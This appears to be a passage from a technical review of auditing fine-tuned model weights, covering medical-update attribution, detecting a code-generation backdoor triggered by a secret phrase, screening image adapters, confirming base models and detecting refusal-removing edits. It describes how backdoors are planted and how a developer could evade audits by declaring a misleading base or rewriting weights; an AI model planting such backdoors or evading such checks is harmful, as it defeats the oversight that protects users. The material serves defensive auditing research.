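The first row is mainly a check, because adding the whole update to the base model reproduces the specialist except for a few components such as the embeddings. The MLP changes were the most effective single group, but randomly selected changes to the same number of weights did better in both models. The researchers therefore did not attribute the medical gain specifically to the MLP matrices.

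These controls can't show that the MLP matrices are unimportant, because the control selections overlap heavily with them. Attention matrices hold only 17% of the weights in MedGemma, so any selection with 83% of the weights must include at least four fifths of the MLP weights. In that model, each matrix type's share of the gain roughly matched its share of the energy. MLP matrices held 65% of the energy and produced 70% of the gain, while attention matrices held 35% and produced 36%. In HuatuoGPT-o1, attention matrices held only 12% of the energy but produced 34% of the gain.

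The HuatuoGPT-o1 percentages are imprecise because the total gain was small. The 95% interval for its first row is 96% to 155%. Removing the attention changes from the specialist left 76% of the gain, while adding only the MLP changes to the base produced 102%. By the paper's formulas, both should give the same model. The gap of about 22 questions may arise because the first test started from the released specialist and the second from the base, and these two models have different embeddings.

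These updates were broad and concentrated in MLP matrices, but neither pattern shows that the models learned new medical facts. Exam practice can also raise exam scores, and the training data may have included some of the questions. The researchers did not test which facts the base models could already state.

To check a claim that a training stage affected only one subject, an auditor should also look at scores on individual tests, not just the average. MedGemma's accuracy on 7,325 nonmedical questions rose by only 0.9 points overall, but it rose by 9.2 points on TruthfulQA and fell by 3.2 points on a test of common sense.

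### A hidden rule in generated code

An auditor may instead look for one particular change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Fatih Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small code-writing model, to follow a hidden rule. If a request contained a secret phrase, such as "the Beech trial", the code the model wrote contacted a web address ending in .invalid instead of .test. The study assumes a company has the base model, the update and a brief describing what the update should change.

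A script condensed the weight change into one page of 80 rows. Forty rows listed words that matched the update's strongest output directions. For the other forty, the script passed single tokens from six example tasks through the last layer's MLP, before and after fine-tuning, and listed the words whose scores rose most. In one backdoored model, the update raised the score of "invalid" at the token "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. GPT-6 Astra then read the page and the brief, and flagged the update if it rated a security problem outside the brief as more likely than not.

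Bulut also tried a simple check that runs the models. It gave the base and fine-tuned models the six example tasks with their correct answers, without the secret phrase, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. The same reviewer then read this list.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
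| Clean, separate random seeds | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean, matched to the backdoored models | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The reviewer correctly described the change in all 40 cases that it caught from the weights. It flagged none of the 47 models after Bulut removed the rows that revealed the rule, and only one when the brief allowed the redirect. The script accounts for most of the reviewer's success, since a fixed rule applied to the same page also caught 40 models, though that fixed rule also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones.

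When backdoors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms. If one update in a hundred had this backdoor, about 72% of the reviewer's weight-based flags would be false.

The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page about the last MLP was empty. A different summary of the weights might have worked better, but for these models, a dozen short runs revealed more than the weight page.

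Bulut had designed the page around this kind of backdoor. The reviewer also caught 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of the 12 that changed one character. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method. A page like this would also be poorly suited to finding new facts, because half of it covers only the 115 tokens in the example answers.

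### Screening image adapters

Sometimes an auditor should not run the model. For example, people have made adapters that let image generators produce child sexual abuse material, and generating images to check such an adapter could itself be illegal. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights alone can reveal an adapter's subject. They used only harmless substitutes, mainly adapters trained on synthetic faces of different apparent ages.

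Their classifier used the strongest output direction in each matrix and scored adapters of a given age group above those of the other groups 99.3% of the time. The same directions did not reveal the adapter's rank, learning rate or optimizer, which the researchers had varied at random. Rescaling the weights or storing them at lower precision hardly affected the result, because neither changes the directions much.

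The researchers tested no harmful adapters, so a flag from this method is a reason to review an adapter rather than proof that it is harmful. The classifier recognizes a broad visual subject, which is much easier than finding individual facts in a language model. Each base model also needs its own version of the classifier.

### An audit in six steps

An auditor can check the weights in the order below. Each step rules out certain errors or claims, and other findings become leads to check in the final tests.

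| Step | What it can rule out | What stays a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the base | An unrelated base | A close match, which may be a sibling |
| Check precision | Counting rounding errors as training | Weights that look unchanged |
| Compare with noise and matched runs | An understated amount of training | An unusual size, shape or direction |
| Locate the change | Effects of matrices that did not change | Concentration in one kind of matrix |
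| Read the content | Very little | Topics, words and possible hidden rules |
| Test facts and behavior | A claim that no facts were new, if the test finds one | A test that finds nothing |

### Confirming the base

Subtracting the wrong base model's weights can produce a difference that looks like a real fine-tuning update. Altaf compared the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine of 0.00 between their weights, so the two did not share a random starting point. Yet the stable rank of their difference was 0.077 of the maximum, close to the 0.080 for the real SFT update and well below the 0.336 for noise. The likely base was a checkpoint that the developers had published on a separate branch.

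A short formula helps to interpret the cosine. If an update is at right angles to the original weights and has relative size δ, the cosine between the old and new weights is

1 / √(1 + δ²)

The real SFT update had a relative size of 0.098, which gives the 0.995 that Altaf measured. Two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms differ by √2 times that norm, or 141%. But size alone would not have been enough to detect the error, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differs from its true base by 156%.

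A high cosine shows that two models belong to the same family, but not that one is the other's direct parent. Two OLMo training runs that did not lead to the SFT model still had a cosine of 0.991 with it. A cosine check would also have missed the probable mix-up in Qi and colleagues' UniReason comparison, where the cosine was about 0.997. The auditor should therefore compare the model with every published relative, including intermediate checkpoints, and investigate the closest one.

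A dishonest developer could exploit this by naming a base that already contains the change. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, studied models from which someone had removed refusals by editing the weights. If r is the direction that represents refusal, with length one, the basic edit to a matrix is

ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

The weight change from this kind of refusal-removing edit has rank one, so it is concentrated in a single direction. Hurtado tested for that concentration together with how differently the model represents harmful and harmless prompts. The combined test detected 53 of 57 edited models but also flagged about 14% of 37 ordinary fine-tunes and merges. Both signals failed when the declared base was another model with its refusals already removed, because subtracting that base's weights canceled most of the edit. Hurtado recommends using a base file cryptographically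 signed by its original publisher.

### Precision, rewriting and merging

The auditor should next check the number format of both checkpoints, because bf16 rounding can hide small changes and create spurious directions. In Altaf's 32-bit runs, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged. If many more weights are identical, the likely cause is rounding or frozen matrices.

A model's weights can also change without changing what the model does. In a Llama-type MLP, doubling the up matrix and halving the down matrix leaves the output the same, but gives updates of 100% and 50%. Reordering the MLP's hidden units in all three matrices also preserves the output, but can reduce the cosine to nearly zero. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested rewrites that preserve the output and found that ordinary weight comparisons became less reliable or failed, while their own lineage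 score did not change. An auditor could use such a score to confirm ancestry, but would still have to undo the rewrite before measuring ΔW.

A released model may also be a mixture of several fine-tuned models. Its update is then a weighted sum of their updates, so the size and rank of that sum do not describe any single fine-tuning stage. *modelDNA* estimates the proportions with a least-squares fit that requires them to add up to 1, and it recovered those of one published mixture to within 0.011. That mixture used DARE, whose random deletions can add noise larger than the update, so a useful update could look almost random.

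### Matched runs and reference models

An auditor can check a developer's account of the training against the size of the update. Suppose the developer reports 500 steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a learning rate that starts at 0.000001 and falls to zero along a cosine curve. The formula for unrelated steps predicts a norm of about 0.26. Even if every step pointed in the same direction, the norm would reach only about 4.7. An auditor who measures 10 has good reason to suspect a higher learning rate, longer training or an undisclosed stage, but can't tell from the norm what the model was trained on.

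Matched runs help interpret an update's shape and direction, but a classifier trained on other people's models may learn to detect how those models were trained. In Paul's experiment, all the healthy adapters came from SFT and the harmful and unhelpful ones they were compared with came from DPO, so the perfect separation between the two groups could reflect the training method. The steering adapters that the classifier rated as healthier produced incoherent text, so their unusual weights may not represent working models.

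Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, avoided this problem with matched pairs. The two models in a pair saw the same prompts in the same order and used the same settings, but one learned to comply with harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The researchers then described each update as a mixture of two reference updates:

ΔW ≈ a·μ_harmful + b·μ_other

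Here μ_harmful is the average update from training on harmful compliance, μ_other is the average update from training on refusals and ordinary tasks, and a and b cannot be negative. The score is essentially a/(a + b). It ranked models trained to comply above models trained to refuse 98.8% of the time, compared with 74% for update size and 68% for spectral statistics. PEFTGuard, a trained detector for backdoored adapters, scored 15%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

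This is the best evidence that weights can distinguish two behaviors when the prompts and training settings are the same. The method still requires references trained from the same base for each behavior of interest. Bulut reports that it needed backdoored references to detect backdoors with secret triggers, and that with them it ranked pairs correctly 72% of the time.

Bao and colleagues did not test new facts. An auditor could train one reference model to answer questions about unfamiliar facts and another to answer the same questions with "I don't know". The averages might be less useful here, because an average over many unrelated facts might mostly reflect their topic and format.

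### From leads to direct tests

An auditor can rule out any matrix that is identical in both checkpoints as the explanation for a change in the model, but even a large change in a matrix may not explain it. Before linking a change in MLP matrices to new knowledge, the auditor should run controls like those in the medical audit. The auditor can then use tools that identify content, such as Diff Mining, to find topics to ask about.

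The claim that a fine-tuning stage added no knowledge is false if the fine-tuned model can correctly answer factual questions that the base model can't, even when the auditor prompts both as thoroughly as in the SLiCK test.

An auditor can also teach the base model the question format, using facts it already knows and training only its attention matrices. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only these matrices adds almost no new facts. If the model can then answer the disputed questions, the original training stage probably made existing knowledge easier to use.

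A test that finds no new facts gives only limited assurance. If 300 randomly chosen questions on a subject reveal none, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such questions would reveal one. In a pool of 100,000 questions, that still allows for almost 1,000 new facts. With private data, the auditor may not know what to ask. An adapter's capacity does limit how much data it could leak, but that limit is usually too high to be reassuring.

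Tests of behavior should compare token probabilities as well as written answers. Without the secret phrase, Bulut's backdoored models almost never followed their hidden rule, but the reviewer caught nearly all of these models from the rise in the probability of "invalid".
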